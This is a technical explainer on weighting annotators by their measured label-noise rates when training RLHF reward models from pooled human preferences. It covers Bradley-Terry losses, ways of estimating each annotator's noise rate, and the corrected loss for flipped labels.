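# Weighting annotators by their label-noise rates when training reward models from pooled human preferences

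## Reward models, pooled preference labels and label noise

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Language model developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model further to produce responses with high reward. The comparisons often come from hundreds or thousands of annotators, some of whom err far more than others, yet ordinary training gives every label the same influence. A proposed improvement is to weight annotators by their label-noise rates, which involves measuring how often each annotator errs, correcting the training loss for those errors, and giving reliable annotators more influence.

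RLHF relies on comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their survey includes a record from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many language models, in which models were asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred the second answer. To learn from such records, engineers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number.

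### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

A comparison contains a choice and no reward values, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 2.2 gives 0.9. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, notes that the zero of the reward scale is therefore arbitrary for each prompt separately.

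The reward margin Δ is the reward of the response labelled better minus the reward of the other one. The loss on a single label is −log σ(Δ). It is 0.69 when the model gives both responses the same reward (Δ = 0), 0.11 when the model ranks them as the label does with Δ = 2.2, and 2.30 when it ranks them the other way by the same amount (Δ = −2.2). Training lowers the average of this loss over all training labels, which is called the empirical risk. This procedure is logistic regression on differences in reward.

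If many annotators judge the same pair and a fraction p of them choose A, this loss is lowest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals p. Training therefore fits the model to the frequencies in the labels it receives, whatever produced them.

### What a pooled dataset records

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) lists the minimum contents of each entry in a preference dataset as a prompt, two responses and a label for which response the annotator preferred. Weighting by annotator also requires an identifier for whoever gave the label, which can be a pseudonymous number. The "annotator" can also be a group that the trainer treats as one source, such as a vendor's team, if its members have roughly the same noise rate.

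Publishers of datasets have often left that field out. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which argues for releasing each annotator's labels, reports that NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 at first gave only the mean of five annotators' scores and that the individual annotations came later. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people judged each pair on a scale from "much better" one way to "much better" the other. The team kept the three most similar judgments for each pair, averaged and rounded them, and dropped the pair if those three were too far apart or cancelled out. Agreement between annotators, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.878, largely because the procedure removes labels that disagree. It also removes the evidence that annotator weighting needs, because nobody can tell from the merged label who the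 outlier was.

Current pools are large. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) drew on over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, with three to five for each comparison. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from five countries. About 2,500 of its prompts each have labels from at least ten people, and individual annotators contributed many conversations. The overlap makes it possible to see which annotators disagree with the others, and a long record for each annotator makes estimates of their noise rates more reliable.

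### Label noise, and what a "class" is for a pair

The clean label of a comparison is the preference label that would have been recorded without annotation error. Annotators sometimes reverse it because they misread a response, get tired, click the wrong button or skip the fact-check. An annotator's noise rate, ρ, is the probability of such a reversal, so labels are clean at ρ = 0 and as random as coin flips at ρ = 0.5.

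The theory behind the correction comes from ordinary binary classification, where each item's clean label is +1 or −1 and the two classes may have different noise rates. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) defines ρ₊ as the probability that a clean +1 becomes a −1 and ρ₋ as the probability of the reverse, and requires ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1. Such noise is class-conditional, meaning that its rate depends only on the clean label. When ρ₊ = ρ₋, the noise is symmetric.

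Unlike an email in spam filtering, a pair of responses has no natural class, because "A is better than B" becomes "B is better than A" if the responses swap names. Defining classes requires fixing an order, for example by labelling a pair +1 if the response shown first is better and −1 if the response shown second is better. Then ρ₊ is the rate at which the annotator picks the second response when the first is better, and ρ₋ is the rate at which they pick the first when the second is better. A difference between the two rates is a position bias.

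Suppose an annotator favours the second response, mislabelling 15% of pairs when the first is better (ρ₊ = 0.15) and 5% when the second is better (ρ₋ = 0.05). If a coin flip decides the display order, the better response is equally likely to appear first or second, so the annotator is wrong 10% of the time. The reward-model loss depends only on Δ, which does not include position. If the trainer randomises the order and then ignores it, the noise is therefore symmetric at the average rate, and a single ρ per annotator is enough. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, show more generally that if the first response is truly better in a share π of the pairs, shuffling gives a symmetric rate of πρ₊ + (1 − π)ρ₋.

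Averaging the two error rates by shuffling is safe when the annotator's bias is towards a position and the order was randomised before the annotator saw the pair. But Nishimori and colleagues also consider an annotator who always picks GPT-4's answer over GPT-3.5's, whatever the quality. If GPT-4's answer always comes first, this looks like an extreme position bias, with ρ₊ = 0 and ρ₋ = 1. Suppose GPT-4's answer is truly better in 80% of pairs. Shuffling after labelling then gives both classes an error rate of 20%, but every error is still on a pair where GPT-3.5's answer was better, so a reward model trained on those labels will learn that GPT-4's answer always wins.

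In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators favoured the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators may have a position bias towards the later response because it makes a fresher impression. Such counts cannot separate the two explanations, but showing the same pair again with the order swapped can. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, did this for a random 10% of its comparisons, and the human verdict stayed the same over 90% of the time on average. Position bias can therefore have affected few verdicts in that pool, but the check takes so little extra work that a new project should run its own.

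### Close calls and recorded errors

Preference labels are random for two reasons. Some comparisons are so close that a careful person could choose either response. Other labels are wrong because they record the opposite of what the person preferred. Only these wrong labels count as label noise here. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for close comparisons, since it assigns a probability near 0.5 to a pair with nearly equal rewards.

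Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) distinguish label noise from the randomness of clean labels in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. In the setting of their theory, a clean label is drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model and then, for some comparisons, is reversed. Even before any reversal, the label need not favour the response with the higher reward.

Comparisons between responses with similar rewards can, on their own, produce many apparent labeling errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels from a Bradley-Terry model with no recording errors, and 33.6% of them contradicted the true order of the rewards. Counting those labels as mistakes would give an estimated noise rate of about a third when the actual rate was zero.

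The two causes are hard to tell apart in real annotators. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten participants judged the same pairs twice, three days apart. They chose the same response again in 58.6% of cases where they had first called it slightly better, and in 73.9% where they had called it much better. These figures are rough because there were 75 comparisons in all, but even exact figures would not show which cause was responsible. An annotator who never errs but prefers one response 71% of the time would make the same choice twice about 59% of the time (0.71² + 0.29²), and so would an annotator with a firm preference and a noise rate of 29%.

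A single label can't reliably show whether it was flipped. Luo and colleagues derive the best possible test, assuming that the true reward difference d is known and that flipped and unflipped are equally likely beforehand. The test is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 38% at a difference of 0.5 and still 10% at 2.2.

The two causes can be distinguished by their effect on easy comparisons. As the reward difference grows, the randomness of close calls fades, while a slip of the finger stays about as likely as before. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an early demonstration of reward learning with neural networks, assumes a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random, on the grounds that human error does not vanish even when the difference is extreme. Since half of all random answers are right by chance, this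 amounts to ρ = 0.05, and the predicted probability cannot exceed 0.95.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark with simulated annotators, models close calls and accidental reversals separately. A constant β sets how closely choices follow the reward. Choices are random at β = 0 and become perfectly consistent as β grows without limit. A separate parameter, ε, sets the probability of an accidental reversal. The learning algorithms tested often did poorly with either kind of noise. Collecting more labels averages out the noise from close calls, because the model's equation already accounts for it, but with accidental reversals, more labels only make the model converge on the wrong probability.

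### What uncorrected flips do to the learned reward

Suppose careful annotators would choose A over B with probability p, and each label then flips with probability ρ. A recorded vote for A is either an unflipped A or a flipped B, so its probability is

(1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p) = (1 − 2ρ)p + ρ.

This is the symmetric case of a formula that *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) gives for any pair of class-conditional rates. With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, it yields 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74. The ordinary loss fits the reward model to the label frequencies, so the model learns 0.74 instead of the true 0.9, and a larger dataset brings it closer to 0.74. The factor 1 − 2ρ is the annotator's reliability, which is 1 for someone who never errs, 0 for someone who chooses at random, and 0.6 here.

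| True probability | Learned with 20% flips | True reward difference | Learned reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

As long as the noise rate ρ is below 0.5, the better response still gets the higher learned reward. But the differences between rewards shrink unevenly. Weak preferences keep more than half their size, while the strongest keep less than a third, so multiplying all the rewards by a constant will not restore the original differences.

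Shen and colleagues deliberately flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of several sizes. As they flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved closer to 0.5. They report that accuracy, which checks only whether the preferred response gets the higher reward, held up until 30–40% of labels were flipped. This slightly overstates the robustness of the worst case, a 7-billion-parameter model that kept 78.9% of its best accuracy at 30% flips; the others kept between 85% and 95%. On one dataset, the added flips also reduced calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the original model was overconfident and moving its probabilities towards 0.5 offset this. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect label noise, and calibration error can also mislead.

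The size of the reward differences matters when the reward model is used to train a language model. In the standard RLHF objective, which Liu and colleagues set out, the language model is trained to maximize reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. At the optimum, the odds of producing A over B are the starting odds multiplied by e^((r(A) − r(B))/τ), where τ sets the strength of the penalty. With τ = 1, the true difference of 2.20 multiplies the odds by 9, while the shrunken difference of 1.05 multiplies them by less than 3.

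In pooled data, the amount of shrinkage depends on the mix of annotators. If half the labels come from people with ρ = 0.05 and half from people with ρ = 0.35, and both groups see the same kinds of prompts, ordinary training behaves as if everyone had ρ = 0.2 and again turns a preference probability of 0.9 into 0.74. If the careful group labels the coding prompts and the careless group labels the medical ones, the same 0.9 becomes 0.86 on code and 0.62 on medicine. The reward model will then learn much larger reward differences on code solely because of who labelled each domain.

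### The proposal, its assumptions and its origins

*Learning from Multiple Corrupted Sources, with Application to Learning from Label Proportions* (Scott and Zhang, 2019) sets out the remedy for binary classification in general. Applied to reward models, it replaces the ordinary loss for each annotator with a corrected loss, whose expected value over the flips equals the ordinary loss on the clean label. Averaging the corrected loss over an annotator's labels gives that annotator's corrected empirical risk. The reward model is then trained to minimise a weighted sum of these risks. The weights add up to 1, rise with the number of labels an annotator gave and fall with the annotator's noise rate.

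The procedure needs three assumptions:

- The trainer knows each annotator's noise rate.
- Annotators err independently of one another.
- The chance of an error depends only on the clean label, so an annotator with ρ = 0.1 slips as often on an obvious comparison as on a subtle one.

Scott and Zhang's analysis assumes that the annotators' whole samples are independent, not just their errors. They acknowledge that crowdsourcing violates this assumption when several people label the same items, and they suggest giving each annotator different items. HelpSteer3-Preference instead collected three to five judgments per comparison.

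None of the work behind the proposal was about reward models. Natarajan and colleagues supplied the corrected loss in 2013 for a single noisy dataset with known noise rates. *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) extended it to other kinds of corruption and to several sources, partly to help people decide which data are worth buying, but weighted the sources only by how many labels each had. Scott and Zhang let the weights depend on the noise rates too, but proved their error bound for kernel methods rather than the neural networks now used as reward models. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) brought the corrected loss to preference data by applying it to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses one flip rate for the entire dataset rather than one for each annotator.

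## Measuring each annotator's noise rate

The correction needs a noise rate for every annotator. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, note that noisy labels alone do not in general determine the noise rates, though they can under extra assumptions. For example, if every careful person would answer some comparisons the same way, the highest probability learned from one annotator's labels will be 1 − ρ, from which the trainer can calculate that annotator's noise rate, ρ. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, call the rate unobservable in practice and tune it like any other training setting. That works for a single rate covering a whole dataset, but tuning several hundred rates, one per annotator, isn't feasible, so the trainer has to collect extra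 evidence about each person.

### Gold questions

The trainer hides gold questions, which are comparisons with trusted answers, among the ordinary comparisons. The share of gold questions that an annotator gets wrong is the estimate of their noise rate, ρ.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold questions should have near-certain answers and look like the rest of the work. To find such questions, they score unlabelled pairs with an existing reward model and keep those whose predicted probability is furthest from 0.5. Human experts can then review these pairs. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the reward model matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about. They recommend using a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred.

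They also ran a test with 90 annotators from Prolific, a platform for paid studies. Each annotator judged which response was safer in nine pairs, two of which were gold. For half the annotators, the gold pairs looked like the others. For the rest, the gold pairs contained an instruction to select a particular response. Annotators who got both ordinary-looking gold pairs right scored 92.2% on the remaining seven, against 81.1% for those who missed at least one. With the instructed version the gap was smaller, 90.3% against 83.3%. Ordinary-looking gold pairs therefore sort annotators better, but two pairs are too few to measure an annotator's noise rate, since the only rates they can yield are 0, 0.5 and 1.

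The main drawback of gold questions is the labelling time they take. *HelpSteer3-Preference* has 40,476 comparisons and 6,400 annotators, with only about 20 to 30 judgments per annotator. Giving every annotator 50 gold questions would take 320,000 judgments, more than the dataset contains. Gold questions are much better suited to a pool of a few dozen people who each label thousands of pairs than to a large crowd.

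Choosing gold questions whose answers are certain also makes annotators look more accurate than they are. Suppose an annotator mislabels 5% of obvious comparisons and 25% of subtle ones, and the training pool has equal numbers of both. Their noise rate over the pool is 15%, but the estimate from a gold set of obvious comparisons will be 5%.

Harder gold questions have the opposite problem, because a careful annotator may prefer the response that the gold label rejects. If careful people split 75 to 25 on a pair, someone who never errs will still miss the gold answer a quarter of the time. A trainer who knows the split p can allow for this. The share m of an annotator's answers that match the gold label equals (1 − 2ρ)p + ρ, so ρ = (p − m)/(2p − 1). With p = 0.75 and m = 0.65, ρ is 0.20. But dividing by 2p − 1 magnifies sampling error, and at this noise rate it takes nearly six such questions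 to match the precision of one obvious question. A reasonable compromise is to draw gold questions from the whole training pool, have several experts answer each, and record both the split and the majority choice.

### Sampling error and shrinkage

Even if every gold answer is correct, a short test gives only a rough estimate of an annotator's noise rate. An annotator who gets 15 of 50 gold questions wrong has an estimated ρ of 0.30. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/50) = 0.065, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.43.

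The annotator's proper weight depends heavily on where ρ falls in that range. Flips shrink the signal in an annotator's labels by a factor of 1 − 2ρ, and the number of labels needed to detect a signal is inversely proportional to the square of its size. The value of a label is therefore roughly proportional to (1 − 2ρ)², which is 0.43 at one end of the interval and 0.02 at the other, a twentyfold difference.

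| Gold questions (30% wrong) | 95% interval for ρ | (1 − 2ρ)² over that interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.64 to 0 |
| 50 | 0.17 to 0.43 | 0.43 to 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.28 to 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.12 |

Noise rates are easier to estimate for good annotators. Someone with two errors in 50 has a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.14, over which (1 − 2ρ)² varies less than twofold. The uncertainty is greatest for the people whose labels are least informative, which limits the harm. But a trainer who uses the raw rates without adjustment will still overweight anyone who got lucky on a short test.

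The standard remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each raw rate toward the pool average, and pulls harder when the test was short:

ρ̂ = (errors + k × pool average) / (gold questions + k).

The constant k acts like a number of imaginary gold questions that each annotator answered at the average noise rate. It should be smaller the more the annotators' true rates differ. If the true rates have mean ρ̄ and variance v, a good choice is k = ρ̄(1 − ρ̄)/v − 1. To estimate v, the trainer subtracts the variance expected from sampling error from the variance of the raw rates.

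Suppose the pool average is 0.15 and the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.08, which gives k ≈ 19. The estimate for the annotator with 15 errors in 50 falls from 0.30 to 0.26. An annotator with 3 errors in 10 has the same raw rate, but their estimate falls further, to 0.20. For an annotator with no errors in 10, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.10, since such a short error-free run may be luck. If the pool combines groups with different training, such as two vendors' teams, each group's average is a better target than the overall average.

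### Expert checks

A project can have an expert relabel a sample of each annotator's finished work instead of preparing questions in advance. The advantage is that the sample is as difficult as the training data. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out how many labels an expert would have to check.

In their model, an annotator pays attention to a share η of the comparisons and guesses on the rest. Half of the guesses come out reversed, so ρ = (1 − η)/2, and η is the same thing as the reliability 1 − 2ρ. The annotator's label matches the expert's with probability

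(1 + c̄η)/2,

where c̄ is the average of 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½) over the comparisons. Here p is the probability that an attentive annotator prefers the first response, and pₑ is the same probability for the expert. On obvious pairs c̄ is close to 1, and an attentive annotator almost always matches. If both probabilities are 0.75 on every pair, c̄ is only 0.25. A perfectly attentive annotator then matches the expert 62.5% of the time, while someone who guesses every label matches 50%. The error in estimating η can't fall faster than in proportion to 1/(c̄√n) for n checked labels, so a c̄ of 0.25 calls for 16 times as many checks as a c̄ of 1.

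Real preference data is often ambiguous, so measuring an annotator's attentiveness can take many checked labels. On three of the four datasets examined, it took 100 to 500 to tell a fully attentive annotator from a less attentive one, even with the best possible test and known true preference probabilities. The fourth dataset had mostly clear comparisons and needed far fewer. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week and the company reviews the work weekly, an expert would have to redo a few hundred of them, so the company might as well have experts do the labelling.

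Experts also make mistakes. If an expert has noise rate ρₑ and errs independently of the annotator, an annotator with noise rate ρ will appear to have a noise rate of ρ + ρₑ − 2ρρₑ when checked against the expert, so two people who each err 10% of the time will differ on 18% of comparisons. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of them, counting cases where only one called a tie. On the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Those reversals could be crowd errors, expert errors or differences in taste, but a trainer who treats the expert labels as correct will count them all as crowd errors.

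### Repeated comparisons

A cheaper check is to show annotators some pairs twice and count how often they change their answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* recommends this over expert checks because it requires no trusted answer and doesn't penalize annotators for unusual tastes. In its model, an annotator gives the same answer twice with probability ½ + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ allows for attentive people who change their minds. A repeated pair is at least as informative as an expert check when 1 − δ ≥ c̄, which is likely when many comparisons are close.

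Even for people with firm preferences, the noise rate inferred from a consistency rate depends on whether their errors are independent across repeats. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the same response again 68.0% of the time overall. Leaving aside the option of a tie, this gives η = 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36 and a noise rate of ρ = 0.32 if annotators either attend to a pair both times or guess both times. If each answer flips independently instead, then (1 − 2ρ)² = 0.36 and ρ is only 0.20.

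Weak preferences could also account for some or all of the changed answers. The formula can't separate them from inattention, because it contains only the product of η and 1 − δ. A project can reduce the effect of weak preferences by repeating only comparisons that the annotator called "much better", where they should be rare. But these tend to be easy pairs, so the estimate will probably be too low, as with easy gold questions.

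Repeating items also fails to reveal mistakes that an annotator makes consistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who reads "helpful" as "informative" when the project meant something else, and so answers very consistently but wrongly. Repeats would also make almost anyone look careless on comparisons that give people no basis for a preference. One annotator in the PRISM dataset rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

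Weighting annotators by consistency also risks shifting the pooled judgment. In a second dataset, where people rated the harmfulness of prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators with below-median inconsistency gave ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Giving these annotators more weight would therefore have made the pooled judgment stricter, whether or not the stricter judgment was correct.

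The design of the repeats can fix some problems. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which asked people how similar pairs of responses were, repeated pairs after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. The delay makes it harder to answer from memory, and the reversal exposes annotators who always click on the left, who would otherwise look perfectly consistent. The study also included pairs of identical responses as attention checks. In a preference task without a tie option, identical pairs have no right answer, but they show whether an annotator favours one side of the screen.

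### Agreement between annotators

If several people label the same comparisons, their agreement contains information about their noise rates without gold questions, experts or repeats. Suppose two annotators have noise rates ρ₁ and ρ₂, err independently, and would give the same clean label to each pair. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a = (1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₂) + ρ₁ρ₂.

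Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

2a − 1 = (1 − 2ρ₁)(1 − 2ρ₂).

If two annotators make errors independently and agree on a fraction A of labels, then 2A − 1 = (1 − 2ρ₁)(1 − 2ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are their noise rates. The left side is agreement corrected for chance, so two annotators who label at random agree half the time and score 0. The right side is the product of their reliabilities. If two equally good annotators agree 73% of the time, then (1 − 2ρ)² = 0.46, so each has a reliability of 0.68 and a noise rate ρ of about 0.16. The same 73% would also fit one perfect annotator and one with ρ = 0.27, so we can't tell from two annotators' agreement alone which of them is worse.

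A third annotator resolves this. Writing g₁₂ for 2a − 1 between annotators 1 and 2, and likewise for the other pairs, the first annotator's reliability is

1 − 2ρ₁ = √(g₁₂ × g₁₃ / g₂₃).

For example, suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 81.5% of comparisons, 1 and 3 on 68%, and 2 and 3 on 64%. The corrected values are 0.63, 0.36 and 0.28. The formula gives annotator 1 a reliability of √(0.63 × 0.36/0.28) = 0.9, and the matching formulas give 0.7 for annotator 2 and 0.4 for annotator 3. The noise rates are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30. The solution requires all three to be better than chance, because the agreement rates would be the same if all three reversed every label.

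The estimate is imprecise when annotators share few comparisons. With 50 shared comparisons, the corrected agreement of 0.28 has a standard error of about 0.14, and the estimate divides by it. In a large crowd, most pairs of annotators share far fewer comparisons or none, so the trainer can instead compare each person with everyone else they overlap with. The corrected agreement equals the person's reliability times the average reliability of the others. If annotators in the pool agree 73% of the time overall, their average reliability is about 0.68, so someone who agrees with the others only 65% of the time has a reliability of 0.30/0.68 = 0.44 and a noise rate of 0.28. Expectation-maximization, an iterative fitting method, uses all the overlaps at once.

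The method overestimates noise when comparisons are close, because the derivation assumed that two error-free annotators always give the same label, and on a close comparison they may sincerely disagree. If both draw their clean labels independently from the same preference probability p, the right side gains an extra factor, the average of (2p − 1)². At p = 0.9 on every pair, that factor is 0.64, and 73% agreement implies a ρ of 0.08 rather than 0.16. The factor is the same for every pair of annotators, provided they all see the same mix of comparisons. Agreement therefore still gives the right ratios between annotators' reliabilities, and a modest set of gold questions, pooled over all annotators, can correct the overall level. Shared mistakes are a bigger problem, because annotators who make the same errors agree more often and look more reliable than they are.

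Many papers report Cohen's or Fleiss' kappa, which corrects the raw agreement rate, a, for the agreement expected by chance from the label frequencies. Kappa equals 2a − 1 when the two labels are equally common, as they should be if display order is random. When one label is much more common than the other, kappa can be useless for estimating noise rates. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for the use of remembered preferences, two annotators who accepted almost everything agreed on 97.75% of one kind of judgment. The agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010.

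### Changes over time

Using a single ρ per annotator assumes the rate is constant, but it can rise as people get tired and fall as they learn the task. Someone who errs on 5% of comparisons in the morning and 35% in the evening has an average rate of 20%, but each morning label is worth about nine evening ones.

In *Reward Lightning* (2026), a video-generation project, five professional annotators rated a pilot batch of 200 pairs and discussed their conflicts, repeating this until agreement stabilised. During the main run, 5% of the pairs were hidden tests, and the team discarded the data of anyone who failed them. Annotators were still learning during the pilot, so the noise rates used for weights should come from the hidden tests.

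Even so, frequent tests detect drift slowly. If someone labels 1,000 pairs a week, testing 5% of them gives 50 tests a week. If their noise rate doubled from 0.10 to 0.20 from one week to the next, a standard significance test comparing the two weeks would miss the change about 70% of the time. Fatigue is easier to detect across the whole pool, by comparing everyone's error rates on gold pairs early and late in a session. If fatigue shows up, the trainer can treat early and late labels as two sources with separate noise rates.

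New instructions can change which response counts as better, so the old gold answers need checking and each annotator's error count should start again. The old error rate should serve at most as an initial guess for the new one.

Payment can also change an annotator's noise rate. In the theoretical analysis by Liu, Cai and colleagues, a company pays a bonus to annotators who pass a quality test. As the number of test questions grows and luck matters less, annotators gain from reducing their effort to just above what they need to pass. If they learn to recognise the gold questions, they can save their effort for those, and the measured ρ will be lower than their noise rate on other questions. Replacing the gold questions regularly makes them harder to recognise.

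### Published agreement rates

Agreement rates from 2025 and 2026 vary widely. Annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples in *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Its kappa of 0.428 equals 2a − 1 and implies ρ ≈ 0.17 if the annotators are equally noisy. By topic, kappa ranged from 0.503 for law and regulation to 0.348 for the arts, which would put ρ at 0.15 and 0.21. Agreement was 66.9% for video preferences in *WorldJen* (2026) and 59.1% for reconstructed scientific figures in *ReFigBench* (2026), though the *ReFigBench* rate comes from only 154 pairs.

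The rubrics paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on its labels. If the experts' errors are independent, the bound is higher, because a model that always gave the clean label would match 1 − ρ, or 83%, of individual labels. The automated judge in *ReFigBench* matched people's decisive choices 72.4% of the time, much more often than people matched each other.

Much of the variation comes from the material and the scoring rather than the annotators. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found substantially higher agreement when it compared three systems of clearly different quality instead of six, several of which were similar. Ties matter just as much. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements between annotators were between a tie and a definite choice. When both annotators picked a side, the average kappa was 0.68, which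 implies ρ ≈ 0.09 if their noise rates are equal. The weighted kappa of 0.890 in *HelpSteer3-Preference* is not a reliable measure of noise rates, because it was calculated after disagreements were filtered in the same way as in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

Counting ties inflated the estimate of label noise on the MT-Bench benchmark. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared chatbot answers. Pairs of annotators agreed 81% of the time when neither called a tie, and 63% when ties were included.

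### Where "20% to 40% noisy" comes from

Papers on preference noise often say that 20% to 40% of preference labels are wrong. A recent example, *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, cites *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which took the range from a table of other people's results rather than measuring it. Most rows in the table are for labels from AI systems or reward models. The one row for human labels gives 19% to 37% on MT-Bench, which is 100% minus the agreement rates of 81% and 63%.

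The rate at which two people disagree is not an error rate, since either of them could have erred. By the formula for equal annotators, 81% agreement implies a ρ of about 0.11, and accounting for close calls would lower that further. The 37% also includes every case where only one person called a tie, which is not a reversal. The human evidence behind the popular figure therefore suggests a noise rate closer to 10% than to 20% to 40%, at least for graduate students on MT-Bench.

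Gao and colleagues measured the effect of noise that they added themselves. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model, treated its scores as the truth, used it to label pairs of summaries and dialogue responses, and corrupted those labels at rates from 5% to 50%. They then trained a smaller language model on the labels with direct preference optimization and counted how often its responses scored higher than those of the original model. Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%. The results were similar whether the errors were random flips, concentrated on close calls, or produced by an inaccurate reward model. By these results, a pool with a noise rate of 11% loses little, while one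 at 40% would gain a great deal from a modest reduction.

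## Correcting the loss for a known noise rate

A trainer who has measured an annotator's noise rate ρ can use it in two ways. The corrected loss adjusts the training loss so that the effect of flipped labels cancels on average. The noisy-label likelihood has the model predict the label the annotator will record rather than the clean one. Both methods lead to the same rewards with unlimited data, but they behave very differently with limited data and a large network, where the noisy-label likelihood is usually the safer choice.

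### The corrected loss

Take a single comparison, and let d be the reward of the response favoured by the clean label minus the reward of the other. The ordinary loss on the clean label is ℓ(d) = −log σ(d). The trainer sees only the recorded label, whose margin Δ equals d with probability 1 − ρ and −d with probability ρ. The aim is a new loss ℓ̃ whose average over those two cases is the clean loss, whichever response the clean label favours:

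(1 − ρ) ℓ̃(d) + ρ ℓ̃(−d) = ℓ(d)

ρ ℓ̃(d) + (1 − ρ) ℓ̃(−d) = ℓ(−d)

These are two linear equations in two unknowns. The coefficients form a matrix with rows (1 − ρ, ρ) and (ρ, 1 − ρ). Its inverse has rows (1 − ρ, −ρ) and (−ρ, 1 − ρ), all divided by 1 − 2ρ, which gives

ℓ̃(Δ) = [(1 − ρ) ℓ(Δ) − ρ ℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ρ).

This is the loss of Natarajan and colleagues for equal noise rates; their general version divides by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋. To prove that it is unbiased, substitute it into the first equation:

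(1 − ρ) ℓ̃(d) + ρ ℓ̃(−d) = [(1 − ρ)² ℓ(d) − ρ(1 − ρ) ℓ(−d) + ρ(1 − ρ) ℓ(−d) − ρ² ℓ(d)] / (1 − 2ρ)

= [(1 − ρ)² − ρ²] ℓ(d) / (1 − 2ρ) = ℓ(d).

At ρ = 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss on the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss on the opposite label. In effect, the model trains towards a probability of 1.33 for the chosen response and −0.33 for the rejected one. These targets average to 1 and 0 over the random label flips, but no model can reach them on a single label. The minus sign comes from the inverse matrix, which, as van Rooyen and Williamson point out, has negative entries and so does not describe a noise process.

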